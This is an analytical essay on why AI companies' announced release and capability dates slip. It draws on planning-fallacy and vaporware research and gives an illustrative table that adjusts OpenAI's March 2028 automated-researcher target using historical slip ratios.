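### The planning fallacy

A company can miss a date without trying to mislead anyone, because people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when similar work has run late before. This tendency is called the planning fallacy.

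In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, a slip ratio of about 0.6. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The average time was also longer than the 49 days they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

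Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while making predictions about other tasks. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long earlier work had taken. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that wouldn't happen again. In another experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the new task did not make overoptimistic predictions. People who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated how long the work would take.

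Some AI delays look like the result of planning around a project's steps rather than around how long past projects took. Musk's second date for Grok 5 was no more realistic than his first. Altman attributed GPT-5's delay partly to unexpected trouble with integration, which fits that kind of planning.

The finding about observers also loosely resembles the gap between companies and outside forecasters. But the observers were estimating how long an ordinary student assignment would take, while the researchers in the AI surveys were estimating when someone would invent something, and in 2016 they showed no consistent bias. Companies also have project managers and records of past releases, which should help them more than memory helps a student.

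### Announcing early to hold off rivals

A company may also announce a date that it doesn't expect to meet. *Truth or Consequences*, by Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), examines "vaporware", meaning products that arrive long after the promised date or never. In its mathematical model, one firm announces a product while another decides whether to enter the same market. If the second firm believes the announcement, it may expect too little profit and stay out. The first firm can therefore gain by promising the product too early, though its reputation suffers if the product is late.

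Bayus and colleagues compared this model with data on personal-computer software, an industry known for late products. The patterns they found were consistent with some firms deliberately using vaporware to discourage competitors. Such data can show that delays are more common where bluffing would benefit the firm, but not whether a particular manager was bluffing.

The clearest way to tell a bluff from the planning fallacy would be to compare a company's public date with its internal schedule. The dates would match if the company was sincere but overoptimistic, and the internal date would be later if it was bluffing. AI developers rarely publish their internal schedules, so outsiders usually can't make this comparison.

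Deliberate vaporware seems unlikely to explain most AI delays. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others were already competing, so an announcement by one could not keep the others out of the market. They also released most of their agents on the day they announced them. Vaporware is a more plausible explanation for Siri and Alexa, since Apple and Amazon had customers who might have switched to ChatGPT. But both companies eventually built what they had described, and they may have believed their original plans.

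### How a target changes the work

A company can meet a target date that was unrealistic when it was set, because the target affects what its employees do. Managers can move people and computing power to the project, postpone other products and drop features that would take too long. OpenAI moved people and postponed products during its "code red" of December 2025.

OpenAI is more likely to have an automated researcher by March 2028 because it has made that a company goal. A target like this is therefore somewhat informative even if nobody at the company thinks it is the most likely date. But meeting the target would not prove that the company is good at forecasting, and the tables don't include delays to projects that lost staff.

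Extra effort also helps less when the work depends on an idea nobody has had yet. A company can hire more engineers to test a finished model, but doubling the staff won't necessarily give an agent research taste. A company under pressure to meet such a target often finds it easier to choose a less demanding definition. OpenAI's definition of an intern became easier to meet as its deadline approached, although the company may have been making a vague term more precise.

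### An illustration with March 2028

A reader could use the pooled ratios to adjust OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, though the result is an illustration, not a forecast. OpenAI announced the target in October 2025, 29 months before the target date. A slip ratio of 0.3 would add 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 months and move the date to December 2028.

| Where the slip ratio comes from | Slip ratio | Months added | Adjusted date |
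|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the release promises | 0.3 | 9 | December 2028 |
| The same, counting only finished products | 0.5 | 15 | June 2029 |
| Google's driverless cars | 0.6 | 17 | August 2029 |
| General Motors' robotaxis | 1.2 | 35 | February 2031 |
| First date for Grok 5, which is a minimum | 2 | 58 | January 2033 |

Using the ratio assumes that delays grow in proportion to lead time. If the median delay of one month applies instead, the adjusted date is April 2028. The record is too limited to show which method is better, because the longest lead time among the 18 promises was 21 months and most were far shorter.

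Applying a ratio from product releases to a capability target has a more basic problem. Most of the promised products were probably close to finished, whereas nobody has yet built a fully automated AI researcher. The driverless-car promises are a better comparison because those companies also had to achieve something new. But those promises are famous partly because they failed, so their ratios are probably too high for a typical capability target.

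The adjustment could also be too large. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, progress may be faster in 2027 than it was when OpenAI chose the date. OpenAI will also decide whether its own system qualifies, so it could announce success in March 2028 with one that still needs a lot of supervision.

Outside forecasts don't narrow the range much. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's target, unless developers deliberately slow down. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a much less demanding milestone, AI that reliably completes software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028.
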